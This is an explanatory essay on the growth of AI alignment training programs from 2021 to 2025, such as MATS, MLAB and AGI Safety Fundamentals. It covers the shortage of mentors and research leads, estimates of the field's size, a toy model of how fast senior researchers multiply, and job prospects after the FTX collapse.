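# The mentorship bottleneck and the criticism of rapid growth in AI alignment training around 2022

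## Alignment training programs and the size of the field in 2022

AI alignment research is meant to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliably pursue what people intend. Until about 2020, few people did it and there was no established way to enter the field. Newcomers read blog posts, tried to work out who was doing what, and wrote to strangers. Over the next two years, a handful of small organisations set up courses, bootcamps and fellowships to bring people in faster. Critics, many of whom worked on alignment themselves, doubted that the field could supervise or employ the graduates of these programs.

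By early 2023, some people doubted the training programs because a person could take a reading course, an engineering bootcamp and a research fellowship and still end up without a supervisor or a job. A researcher at FAR AI, a non-profit alignment lab, described this problem in a comment on Severin's *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see* (2023). The researcher did not object to the programs themselves, and named four where junior people could pick up skills in a few months. But the big labs could take only a few people a year. More organisations would have helped, but a new organisation needs experienced people with good judgement and a research plan, and the field had too few of them. So the default for anyone who wanted to stay was to become an independent researcher, working on alignment with a grant but without an employer or a regular supervisor. The FAR AI researcher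 doubted that many people would grow into senior researchers that way, and added that a couple of failed years of independent research look worse on a CV than a mediocre PhD.

Another commenter in the same thread had spent nine months building skills and a few more working independently, and had narrowly missed out on jobs at two London labs. Akash Wasil, who advised newcomers on careers and funding, was less worried. He argued that competition for places is not necessarily bad for a field, and that independent alignment work was still easier to fund than most other independent research. It is unclear from one comment thread how common the predicament was. The timing was also unusually bad, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had been a large source of grants, had collapsed in November 2022.

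### Research leads, research contributors and agendas

A field can have too few senior researchers and too many junior ones at the same time because the two do different work. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide for newcomers, gives the usual distinction, adapted from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. A research lead chooses a research direction, defends it and directs others in it. A research contributor carries out experiments or engineering within a direction that a lead has set. Leads are valuable mainly for picking good projects, and contributors for executing projects quickly. The jobs overlap, since a lead who can't execute will pick badly and a contributor makes small choices of direction every day. DeepMind still had separate titles for them (research scientist and research engineer), while OpenAI and Anthropic used a single title for both.

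A lead needs research taste above all, which the guide defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. Most leads had a PhD, but in April 2022 the guide's writer could name ten people without one who were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding. The guide puts mentorship from a great researcher and the chance to practise first among the ways to become a good lead.

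People who set a research agenda are at the top of the scale. An agenda is a connected set of questions and methods based on one view of what the alignment problem is. The guide's examples are Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. Olah's agenda is to find out what the internal components of trained neural networks compute. It rests on the view that people can't trust a system whose workings they don't understand. Other researchers thought this was beside the point and worked on mathematical theories of agents. The field was usually called pre-paradigmatic because its researchers did not yet agree on the problem, the methods or what counted as progress.

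Newcomers who wanted to lead alignment research couldn't rely on textbooks and problem sets as much as students in a settled field can. They had to learn whose questions were worth asking, and the people who could teach them that were the leads themselves. Theoretical alignment also had very few junior positions where they could work in the meantime. As of May 2022, the guide's writer knew of only one organisation with contributor posts in theory, the Alignment Research Center.

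### What the programs did

The programs differed most in whose time they used. Two of them could use tutors who knew the material well enough to teach it but did not need to be doing their own research.

AGI Safety Fundamentals was a reading course on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. It began in Cambridge in 2021 with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the notice for the 2023 round, participants read and met online in small groups for eight weeks, then did a four-week project, all at about four hours a week. The 2022 alignment course drew 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of roughly £440 a student. Of the 342, 18 were working on AI safety when they started and 123 were about two years later, according to *2022 AI alignment course impact*, an assessment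 by BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course. BlueDot Impact's staff did not credit the course with the whole increase. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field. The staff believed that most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course.

MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, taught machine-learning engineering to people who could already program well. Redwood Research, an alignment lab in Berkeley, ran it with Lightcone Infrastructure in January 2022. The first announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, offered about 20 places over three weeks, and 28 people took part. Redwood then hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and a seventh person declined an offer. Six hires is a better yield than it looks, because about two thirds of the participants were students who could not have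 taken a job immediately. Redwood planned for about 40 participants in the second round, in August 2022. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* required prospective teaching assistants either to know the material already or to have a month free beforehand to learn it, which suggests that new tutors could be prepared in about a month.

In 2022, AGI Safety Fundamentals was so short of discussion leaders that its organisers were sending last-minute messages to acquaintances to find more. BlueDot Impact calls this shortage a significant barrier to growth. It later solved the problem by hiring teaching fellows who each lead several groups, but programs that relied on alignment researchers as mentors had no comparable solution.

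The largest of those was the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), then called SERI MATS because the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran it. It began as a way to help one mentor supervise more people. Evan Hubinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took 14 people from the reading course while the Stanford group handled interviews and logistics. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations from December 2021, Hubinger described spending half an hour a week with each of the 14 and then, after cutting the group in half, an hour a week with each who remained. Both arrangements took seven hours of his time a week, not counting reading or preparation. By the summer of 2022 the program had about 6 mentors and 31 fellows, according to a commenter on Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety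 Researchers* (2022). It consisted of a month of reading, a two-week trial with the mentor and eight weeks of research in Berkeley. The typical entrant was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject. Some alumni took jobs at Anthropic and MIRI, and others founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

Redwood's other program, REMIX (the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), was a short internship in the kind of research Olah had pioneered. Its participants did research rather than exercises, so it relied on Redwood's researchers more than the bootcamp had. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) was a fellowship that paired researchers from other disciplines with alignment mentors, to widen the range of people thinking about the problem. It assembled a more varied group than similar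 programs did, but had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

Refine was the smallest program and differed from the others in using one generalist mentor instead of specialists. Conjecture, a London alignment company, ran it for five people from August to October 2022, in the hope of getting research agendas unlike the existing ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five produced such an agenda. The design spared established researchers' time during the program, but five of them had agreed to judge at least some of the output at the end.

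### How many people worked on alignment

The usual estimate for 2022 is about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. It comes from McAleese, who listed the organisations working on AI safety, estimated how many full-time technical researchers each had, and arrived at a total of 277, with a range from 99 to 558. A parallel count of people in governance, policy and similar work came to 86. McAleese included only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded research on self-driving cars or biased algorithms, and counted engineers and analysts as researchers, along with scientists.

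The groups were small, and many were new. By this count, OpenAI and DeepMind had about 20 technical safety researchers each, Anthropic had 15, Redwood had 12, and most of the others had 10 or fewer. McAleese gave founding dates for 17 organisations and academic groups, nine of which started in 2021 or 2022.

The largest entry in the table is "Other", with 80 people. McAleese compiled it by hand from people who posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and did not belong to any of the listed organisations. It includes independent researchers, graduate students, and participants in MATS and Refine. The standard estimate of 300 people in the field therefore includes some of the trainees whose prospects were in dispute, and not all of them could supervise someone.

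Nobody seems to have counted how many people in the field could mentor newcomers. A crude estimate can be made from the mix of staff that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood expected to hire, which the pipeline interviews give as one researcher to two research engineers and one infrastructure engineer. If the roughly 200 people outside the "Other" row had divided that way, about 50 would have been researchers, and not all of those would have been leads. Groups that did theory had fewer engineers, so the true number may have been higher, but it is hard to get an estimate much above a hundred.

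Other estimates of the size of the whole field vary widely. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, a forum post from January 2023, combined three methods. One of them gave a range of 125 to 1,848 technical workers. McAleese's own data, lightly reclassified, gave 110 to 552. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested about 100 in 2022, reasoning that there were about ten groups of about ten people each. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as working in the field. A PhD student with a sympathetic supervisor, for example, is a borderline case.

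The argument about growth holds whichever figure is right. In 2022 one reading course offered places to 342 people, more than McAleese's estimate of the number of technical alignment researchers worldwide. Most of the people offered places did not intend to become research leads, and some never meant to work in the field. But if even one in five had wanted a mentor, that would have been nearly 70 people, more than twice the number of fellows MATS had that summer.

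80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The 2025 total is not comparable with the 2022 estimate of 300 people doing technical work, because it includes policy and governance, where much of the growth took place. Around 600 people were doing technical work in 2025, about double the 2022 estimate. Training seems to have grown even faster. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programs, have forecast about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 alone.

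### The dispute from 2021 to 2023

Most of the later criticisms were circulating before most of the programs existed. In the pipeline interviews of December 2021, Hubinger said that no existing organisation could grow quickly and suggested founding a new one to house people. Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine, described the same vicious circle as the FAR AI researcher: there was plenty of money but too few places, and no way to start an organisation without experienced staff. The pseudonymous researcher Janus worried that publicity for alignment would attract many more people to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful whatever its effect on safety. The interviewer warned that the sample was not random and left out most very senior people to save their time. Many interviewees wanted the field to grow, but the interviewer discounted this too because so many people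 were trying to get in.

In July 2022, Shimi's case for Refine shifted the argument from how many people were being trained to what they were learning. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes MATS as an accelerated PhD that is good at staffing existing research agendas but poor at generating new ones, because students absorb their mentor's view of the problem along with the skills. In November, Conjecture announced that it planned no second round of Refine. In early 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped run the first MLAB, closed its shared Berkeley offices for people working on AI risk, partly because it had doubts about the growth it had been supporting.

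The MATS organisers responded in May 2023 with *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. They called the criticisms "real and important concerns" and set out to answer three:

- Training programs produce more aspiring alignment researchers than there are jobs or further training places for them.
- They add to the excitement about AI and speed up its progress, because some of the people they encourage end up doing capabilities research.
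- They lower the quality of the field's thinking by bringing in too many people who are naive or who practise deference, adopting a view because a respected person holds it.

The answer to the charge of overproduction is almost entirely about jobs and funding. It barely covers the shortage of people to supervise the newcomers, which the FAR AI researcher had put first.

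## Why the supply of supervisors limited how many researchers could be trained

In the same month as MATS's public reply, Ryan Kidd, one of the program's directors, argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that the main obstacle to running more alignment projects at once was a shortage of good research leads. He also argued that the best way to produce more leads was good mentorship alongside a cohort of peers. If both claims are true, the shortage sustains itself, because training new leads takes existing leads' time. The memo is a set of discussion notes that gives most of its points a single line, so some of the reasons and evidence have to come from other sources.

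### What a mentor supplies

A beginner who wanted to learn machine-learning engineering in 2022 had plenty of courses, and could notice most mistakes quickly because the code crashed or the network didn't learn. Mistakes in research take much longer to notice. Someone working alone can spend four months on a question before finding out that the answer doesn't matter, or that the method could never have produced one. A mentor who hears about the project every week can often point this out in the first two weeks. Kidd calls this "short, high-quality feedback loops".

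Much of a supervisor's feedback is about mistakes that other people have already made. In its early research, for example, Redwood tried to train a language model so reliably that it would never write a passage in which someone gets hurt. When that fell short, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the problem and then gave up. An academic who advised them said afterwards that they should have been able to decide to stop within a month or two. Part of the delay came from not knowing the literature, and at one point the team was stuck for a few weeks on a difficulty that other researchers had already described. A newcomer working alone on a grant would probably have lost more time than these full-time researchers, who had an outside adviser.

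Some of what a mentor knows isn't in the literature. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Hubinger called training the hardest part of growing the field. Newcomers need a working picture of AI and of how it could go wrong, and he thought the easiest way to get one was to copy it from someone else. Reading isn't enough because a reader can't question a text to find its weak points. Another interviewee, who had a grant to study a senior researcher's theories, described trying to learn from the Alignment Forum, where every post linked to several more and a beginner couldn't tell which were any good. They wanted one-to-one calls to pass on tacit knowledge, perhaps with recordings for everyone else.

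Published papers can also mislead people who have nobody to ask about them. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that papers on the inner mechanisms of neural networks had led them to think researchers understood more than they did, though they said they might have read the papers carelessly. They spent months on the subject before learning something that a colleague who already knew could have told them in a short conversation.

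Judgment about which questions matter is the hardest thing to pass on. An organiser of AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out a research project, said that participants often didn't pick good projects. Mentors had little interest in participants' ideas, and few returned for another round. The camp therefore planned to have mentors propose the projects. This probably gave participants better projects, but it also gave them less practice at choosing, the skill a future lead needs most.

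All of this applies to apprentices in any science, but it matters more in a pre-paradigmatic field, where trainees have fewer ways other than asking a mentor to learn that an idea is bad. Kidd writes that alignment has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary academic science, except possibly in the study of networks' inner mechanisms. Researchers in 2022 couldn't run experiments on the systems that worried them most. Kidd adds that new kinds of AI change which dangers are likely. A lead who has only inherited an argument for a research direction won't know whether it still holds after such a change.

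One of the anonymous interviewees in 2021 drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that senior people might not have more insight than anyone else if the field really is pre-paradigmatic. Kidd's memo doesn't answer this objection, which seems right about choosing a research direction. But a senior researcher who is wrong about the best direction still knows how to design an experiment, which ideas have already failed and which papers not to trust. So the case for mentors is stronger for learning research skills than for choosing a direction.

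Survey answers from MATS suggest that mentorship was the most valuable part of the program, but not the only valuable part. In the winter of 2023–24, scholars rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10, and 38% called it the most valuable part. About a quarter of respondents didn't name any part, so this was roughly half of those who did. Kidd's claim was about peers as well as mentors, and MATS scholars spent far more time with each other than with their mentors.

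### Why bootcamps were easier to copy

Kidd argues that leads are the scarce input because contributors are fairly easy to train or hire. Machine-learning tutors are plentiful, so MLAB and ARENA, a later engineering bootcamp, could run at scale. Other groups had already started similar bootcamps, WiMLAB and CAMLAB. The pool of possible contributors is also larger because, in Kidd's view, they don't have to share the field's aims as closely as leads do. Contributors also cost less, and a good lead can bring in outside funding.

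The memo calls contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one. Adding engineers speeds up an existing project, up to a point, while adding a lead allows another project to start. Kidd cared about this because he wanted the field to try many approaches at once, and a field that does so runs out of leads first.

Kidd's best evidence is about MIRI, which had not been hiring for a long time. When a MATS alumnus joined to lead a team, MIRI immediately hired five people. Evidently the institute had the money and could find the people, but had lacked someone to direct them. The other examples are weaker. Kidd notes that few alignment organisations had started despite enormous interest, and that safety teams at the big AI companies were still small even though Anthropic was hiring heavily. A shortage of leads would explain both, but the collapse of FTX six months earlier would also explain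 why so few organisations had started, and a company's preference for spending on products would also explain a small safety team.

The 2021 interviews give some independent support, since they took place when money was plentiful. One anonymous interviewee said few people could both do alignment research and manage it, as the head of a university laboratory does, and that these skills take time to develop. JJ Hepburn, whose organisation AI Safety Support advised newcomers, suggested asking every major group why it wasn't twice as big. Hepburn suspected that money wasn't the reason and wondered whether the problem was assessing people. Assessment takes a lot of work, and reviewers worry more about accepting a bad candidate than about rejecting a good one.

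Hepburn's suspicion overlaps a good deal with Kidd's explanation, though it could also be a rival to it. In a field with few accepted tests of quality, the people who can tell which newcomers are promising are mostly the people who could supervise them. The time they spend assessing newcomers leaves them less time for supervision.

### A rough model

A toy model can roughly illustrate how much a shortage of mentors slows the training of researchers. Nobody in the debate proposed this model.

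Suppose that each senior researcher trains *m* people a year and that a share *p* of them become senior *T* years later. This year's new seniors were then in training *T* years ago, when there were fewer seniors to train them. If the number of seniors grows at a steady rate *g*, there were e^(−gT) times as many *T* years ago as there are now. So the growth rate has to satisfy

g = p·m·e^(−gT)

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, or 3.15 scholars per mentor. It ran two cohorts a year, which gives *m* = 6.3. MATS also gives the number of mentors as 23, which would lower *m* to about 5.5. There is no good figure for *T*, and two years is a somewhat optimistic guess.

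| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Years for the number of seniors to double |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, m = 6.3, T = 2 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| p = 2%, m = 6.3, T = 2 | 0.10 | 6.8 |
| p = 10%, m = 3.15, T = 2 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| p = 10%, m = 6.3, T = 4 | 0.24 | 2.9 |

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured. The closest thing to an estimate comes from MATS mentors, who thought that 16% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could found a new research organisation within a year. This is probably too high, because the mentors were forecasting what scholars could do and had just spent ten weeks with them. The number of people doing technical work in the field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the number of seniors grew at the same rate, which is far from certain, *p* would be about 6%.

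The model also shows why larger classes may not help. Only the product of *p* and *m* matters, so a mentor who takes on twice as many people but halves each one's chance of becoming senior gains nothing. Mentors seem to have a fairly fixed number of hours to give. Hubinger spent seven hours a week on his trainees whether he had fourteen or seven. Two years later, the median MATS scholar reported two hours of contact a week with their mentor, or about six hours for a mentor with three scholars.

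The model leaves out several things. Some senior researchers don't mentor anyone, and if half of them don't, the doubling time is the 3.3 years in the third row. Even those who do may not mentor every round. Only 7 of the 23 mentors in that MATS cohort had mentored for the program before. The model also leaves out people leaving the field, which would slow growth, and senior people arriving from universities or companies, which would speed it up. Finally, it doesn't include the research time lost to mentoring. About three quarters of the MATS mentors said mentoring took time from projects they would otherwise have worked on.

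The biggest problem is that mentors' time didn't fully determine *m*. MATS was short of money that winter and couldn't admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted, even after it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people. So the mentors had some capacity left, although 95% said that time spent on another scholar would take away from their own projects. For this cohort at least, funding was a tighter limit than mentors' time.

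### REMIX as a test

Redwood Research tried to have many inexperienced people do research at the same time in REMIX, its interpretability program of winter 2022–23. It expected to take 30 to 50 participants for at least a month each and required no experience in interpretability. After a week of training, participants would work in small groups to explain how a small language model produced a particular behaviour.

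Redwood's staff thought this kind of work was hard to spread over many people because it lacked a clear standard of evidence, so a large group would produce a lot of unreliable explanations. They believed they now had a partial solution in causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation automatically. If an explanation implies that some of the activity inside the network is irrelevant to a behaviour, the method replaces that activity with activity from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour persists. Although the method can't confirm an explanation, only reject it, Redwood expected it to make reviewing everybody's work far more efficient.

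In effect, causal scrubbing was meant to take over part of a mentor's job. A team could use it to find out quickly that an explanation was wrong, but not to judge whether the behaviour had been worth explaining or what to try next. For that advice, Redwood planned to rely partly on participants who would arrive early, learn the tools and act as team leaders. These leaders would have been only a few weeks ahead of the people they advised.

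In March 2023, a group of anonymous critics wrote that many REMIX projects had had too little research mentorship and had failed in predictable and avoidable ways. They based this on conversations and didn't name the projects or say how many had failed, so their claim rests on people's impressions. It was part of a wider criticism that Redwood had grown without enough senior machine-learning researchers. The critics said the most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which is about as much experience as a new PhD graduate has. They thought this shortage was partly responsible for at least two abrupt changes of research direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs.

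Headcount doesn't show that REMIX was short of supervisors. Redwood had around 10 researchers when the critics wrote and 15 at its peak, or between two and five participants per researcher, while MATS had three scholars per mentor. The dispute is about whether Redwood's researchers were experienced enough. The academic who had advised Redwood thought the critics underrated them and considered Shlegeris comparable to a research scientist at a top university. Some of the critics then revised their opinion. REMIX teams also got outside help from Nanda, who advised them on calls. In *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, he published a recording of one and described detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher as one of the best ways to improve.

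Redwood's chief executive replied to the critics without addressing the point about REMIX, but conceded something close to it. Redwood's most important error, the chief executive wrote, had been trying to grow too quickly, which strained managers who had little experience. Two people whom the critics' account links to Redwood's main funder had warned about this several times. The chief executive expected a smaller staff to mean better management for each person. Kidd's memo, written from outside Redwood, gives a similar explanation, that Redwood shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers.

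Projects may also have been disappointing because the research direction was poor. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX began. During a week's break in December 2022, Shlegeris grew increasingly sceptical that the whole approach was worth much effort. Better mentoring could have saved the teams some errors, but it couldn't have made the approach more useful.

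These explanations aren't entirely separate, since research leads are responsible for choosing a direction. A lab with more experienced leads might have doubted this one before inviting several dozen people to Berkeley. But Shlegeris said at the outset that Redwood was running REMIX partly to train people and learn how to run large projects, reasons that didn't depend on the results. Without a list of the projects and what became of them, REMIX is only weak evidence that the supply of mentors was the limit. Redwood's trouble managing its own staff is better evidence, because the people responsible admitted it.

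### Ways of saving mentors' time

The easiest remedy was to teach existing ideas in ways that took less of mentors' time. The forum post *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?* lists senior researchers' mentoring time first, then suggests exercises, a textbook and seminars to use less of it. Among the people interviewed in 2021, Shlegeris similarly wanted more problem sets, and Shimi wanted an alignment textbook. Such material can save mentors from explaining the same ideas to each new person, but it can't provide feedback on a trainee's own project. Refine tried a more radical way to spare specialists, using a single generalist mentor.

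MATS hired staff to help scholars with their projects. From the winter of 2022–23, its Scholar Support team met scholars individually to help them plan their research and get unstuck. MATS said the team was meant to add to what mentors provided, solve scholars' problems so that they had more time for research, and deal with troubles they wouldn't take to their mentors.

The last aim came from a worry about mixing support with evaluation. A mentor's opinion can decide whether a scholar gets a grant or a job, so a scholar who is struggling has good reason to hide it. In *Air gapping evaluation and support*, Kidd argued more generally that evaluators look for flaws and want all the information they can get, while people who give support need to hear about flaws in confidence. Kidd proposed giving the two jobs to different people and restricting what passes between them. Commenters raised some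 doubts. One said that people in the field were often very open with funders and employers because they wanted those decisions to be good. Another had stopped being open after finding that evaluators gave no chance to clear up misunderstandings. A third pointed out that managers everywhere do both jobs.

At first, MATS's Scholar Support staff usually didn't meet mentors, which protected scholars' privacy but meant mentors learned little from the staff. In late 2023, MATS tried having a staff member check in weekly with each of one mentor's scholars and send the mentor a summary. The mentor said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS adopted this arrangement, called Research Management, for most of the program and kept a separate community manager for personal problems.

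The gains from Research Management were modest. The median mentor that winter reported that it saved them four productive hours and helped them get 10% more done, and the median scholar also reported getting 10% more done. If each mentor could therefore train 10% more people, the doubling time in the first row of the table would fall from 2.1 years to 2.0. MATS also didn't treat its staff as a replacement for mentors. It said in a funding request that it limited the number of scholars under less engaged mentors, unless the applicants seemed able to direct themselves.

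Another remedy was to give scholars more time. MATS added a four-month extension because two months was sometimes too short to tell who was promising. Mentors stayed involved but met their scholars less often, so the extension took relatively little of their time. The extension that began in April 2024 had 36 scholars, up from 26 in the previous one. MATS reports that 75% of them published their results as a paper, a forum post or code, and that conferences accepted 57% of the published work. These are good results for people at that stage. They show that scholars could finish a project with less supervision, which is a step towards leading one but still some way short of it.

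Some people were more optimistic and thought that strong junior researchers could lead teams within a year or two. For example, three MATS alumni had started teams or organisations by May 2023, about a year and a half after Hubinger took on his first group. However, many MATS scholars already had years of technical training when they arrived, so their full training had taken longer than that. Kidd was more cautious, writing in a comment on an outside evaluation of MATS that producing a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate, and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors.

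The toy model suggests that early promotion helps only if a decent share of people succeed. If *p* is 10%, cutting *T* from two years to one shortens the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.7. If *p* is 2%, the same cut shortens it from 6.8 years to 6.2, which is hardly worth the risk of putting people in charge before they are ready.

### What employers said in late 2025

More than two years after Kidd's memo, employers were still describing the same shortage. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, for-profit safety organisations, government bodies and foundations. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and one person conducted all the interviews and wrote up the results. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. The report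 covers technical work better than governance, where there were fewer interviews. MATS has an interest in the answer, since it supplies people who have had a mentor. But the interviewees had to supervise new staff or pay for them, so they were in a good position to know.

According to the interviewees, a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major constraint on technical organisations. Funding didn't remove this limit, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops. Organisations responded by hiring only people who needed almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own agenda. A promising junior who would have been useful after a year of guidance was therefore hard to place, even where there was funding for the post.

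The shortage also affected how organisations judged candidates. An organisation with no supervision to spare couldn't risk a bad hire, and the interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague who had it, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A reference from a known safety researcher counted for much more than one from an ordinary professor, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Mentors therefore supplied credible references as well as training. Someone who learned the same skills alone would have nobody to vouch for them, so independent researchers were at a disadvantage even when they were good.

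Fellowships such as MATS let employers watch people work, but some interviewees said that three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, which would screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. These requests serve different purposes. A month may be enough to see whether someone fits into an existing team, but employers would learn little about whether that person could lead one. The interviewees also wanted mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help graduates get hired but take a little more of the mentors' time.

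Some of the larger, well-established organisations had people who could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring.

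## Whether there were jobs for the people who were trained

Organisations short of supervisors hire few juniors, and a junior without a job has little chance of becoming a supervisor. The FAR AI researcher described this loop in early 2023, saying that a field with few senior people starts few organisations, which offer few jobs, so newcomers end up working alone on grants and few become senior.

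Kidd's version of the problem was about mentors' hours, but trainees also needed paid work after the mentoring ended. A MATS scholar had a mentor for a few months, while becoming senior takes years that somebody has to pay for. A program could mentor everyone well and still lose most of them if they couldn't find paid work.

There are ways out of this loop. Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that people who had left existing labs founded Anthropic, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center, and suggested an incubator to help more senior staff do the same. Senior people can also come from universities, and a company or government can create posts without waiting for an alignment researcher to found an organization. The disagreement is about whether enough people could take these routes to match the number in training.

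The figures for 2022 suggest that there were too few jobs for the people who were trained. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety organisations was growing by about 14% a year and the number of researchers by about 28%. Starting from 20 organisations and 300 researchers, that is roughly three new organisations and 84 more researchers in a year. The 2022 reading course alone had about four times as many participants as there were new researchers. These growth rates are uncertain, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding and left out organisations that had closed, which probably makes growth look faster than it was. However, jobs also open up without any growth when people retire or leave.

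### Working alone on a grant

The independent researchers in the thread mostly complained about the lack of feedback. The one who had narrowly missed out on jobs in London found it slow to test ideas alone and hard to know whether to stick with one or try another, and had to work constantly to get any comment from more experienced people. Another had given up income and career prospects to work on alignment full time, and missed having someone who could share routine coding or point out mistakes.

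Failed research also hurts an independent researcher more than it hurts a PhD student, because the student usually still gets a degree that employers outside the field recognise.

The FAR AI researcher thought that no other field left junior researchers to work by themselves. Someone replied that Einstein had done his best-known early work outside a university, and that pre-paradigmatic research is easier to do alone than research in a settled field. On this view, most independent researchers would produce nothing useful, but a few who founded a new approach could justify the cost of all the others.

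That may be a good argument for a funder, who can spread money over a hundred people, but it is much less attractive to any one of them. Einstein also had a salary from the Swiss patent office in 1905, so he would still have had an income if a paper had failed. The FAR AI researcher accepted that some people do well alone, and named John Wentworth and Marius Hobbhahn. But Hobbhahn, who went on to co-found Apollo Research, later told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program, so one of the two examples of successful independence had crucial help from a training program.

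Wasil objected that alignment was generous compared with PhD programs, many of which accept fewer than 10% of applicants, with some then requiring students to find their own grants or spend much of their time teaching. Wasil also thought that some newcomers failed to get money because they didn't know which funders to approach or how much to ask for, which is a much easier problem to fix than a shortage of senior researchers.

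The FAR AI researcher agreed with nearly all of this, saying that competition was good for the field and that the complaint had never been about funding. The researcher also admitted to not knowing how the big labs chose people, so the labs might still have thought the applicants weren't good enough. But the researcher still held that grants, however easy to get, don't turn juniors into seniors. Wasil answered that the best juniors could lead teams within a year or two, though neither of them had data on this.

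### The collapse of FTX

The default path depended on grants, and a large part of the grant money disappeared in November 2022. FTX executives had set up the Future Fund, which had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The fund had given the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million. Some grantees feared they would have to return their grants in FTX's bankruptcy proceedings.

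The other big funder, Open Philanthropy, then paused most new grants in its longtermist programs, which aimed to improve the long-run future and included AI safety. But it promised in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* to honour existing commitments and to keep making some urgent grants, especially small ones. It expected to ask many applicants to wait for a month or so and then fund them within three months. Its call to affected grantees invited people who had lost FTX money to apply, but did not guarantee them funding.

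Open Philanthropy's standard for funding remained higher after its pause ended in January 2023. Its *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* repeated the earlier warning that it would have to fund a smaller share of proposals and might give less to some projects it would once have supported generously. FTX's former grantees were now competing for the same money, and Meta's share price had fallen, which mattered because the foundation's main donor was a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy also mentioned that its spending had been rising and that the community it funded was growing, so the increase in people seeking grants was one reason each grant became harder to get.

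People in the thread wrote within about two months of the worst of the FTX collapse, so some of their gloom was probably temporary. But the loop existed before the collapse. Shimi had described it in December 2021, when there was plenty of money but still nowhere to put people. The collapse made the default path riskier for newcomers who were already on it.

### MATS's reply

MATS argued in May 2023 that its alumni were creating jobs as well as looking for them. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* names Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a team at MIRI as alumni-founded groups that were recruiting other people, and mentions plans for others, including a centre in Paris. MATS also expected the new public interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders, and wanted competent safety researchers to be available when those employers started hiring.

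This was a bet on future demand, and it went fairly well. In its announcement for the program's ninth round, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The British government set up the institute later in 2023, without waiting for independent alignment researchers to become senior. The FAR AI researcher was right in early 2023 that the AI companies could take only a few people a year, but their safety teams later grew beyond that limit.

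Organisations founded by alumni have created jobs for other graduates, but they are unlikely to have employed most of them. MATS reports that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, and that 80% work on AI safety or security. Out of every 100 alumni, that would be ten founders and 70 others in the field. If the founders worked in pairs, their five organisations would each have to hire 14 alumni to employ the other 70. A few might, but most new organisations are smaller than that, and they also hire people from outside MATS.

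MATS also argued against judging it by immediate hiring because it counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-related work there or gained skills that would get them into the field later. This is reasonable for a PhD student who changes topic. It is harder to accept for someone who returned to an ordinary engineering job. Almost any technical job builds skills that could be useful one day, so that outcome can only count as a success once the person comes back to alignment work.

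### What became of the graduates

BlueDot Impact followed up the participants in its 2022 reading course and found 123 working on AI safety, which is the best evidence that newcomers did find work. The staff compared the CVs and career plans in people's applications with what they could find about each person online, and also sent a survey in January 2024. Searching for everyone avoided the bias in surveys, which successful people are more likely to answer. But the staff were assessing their own course and decided themselves which work counted.

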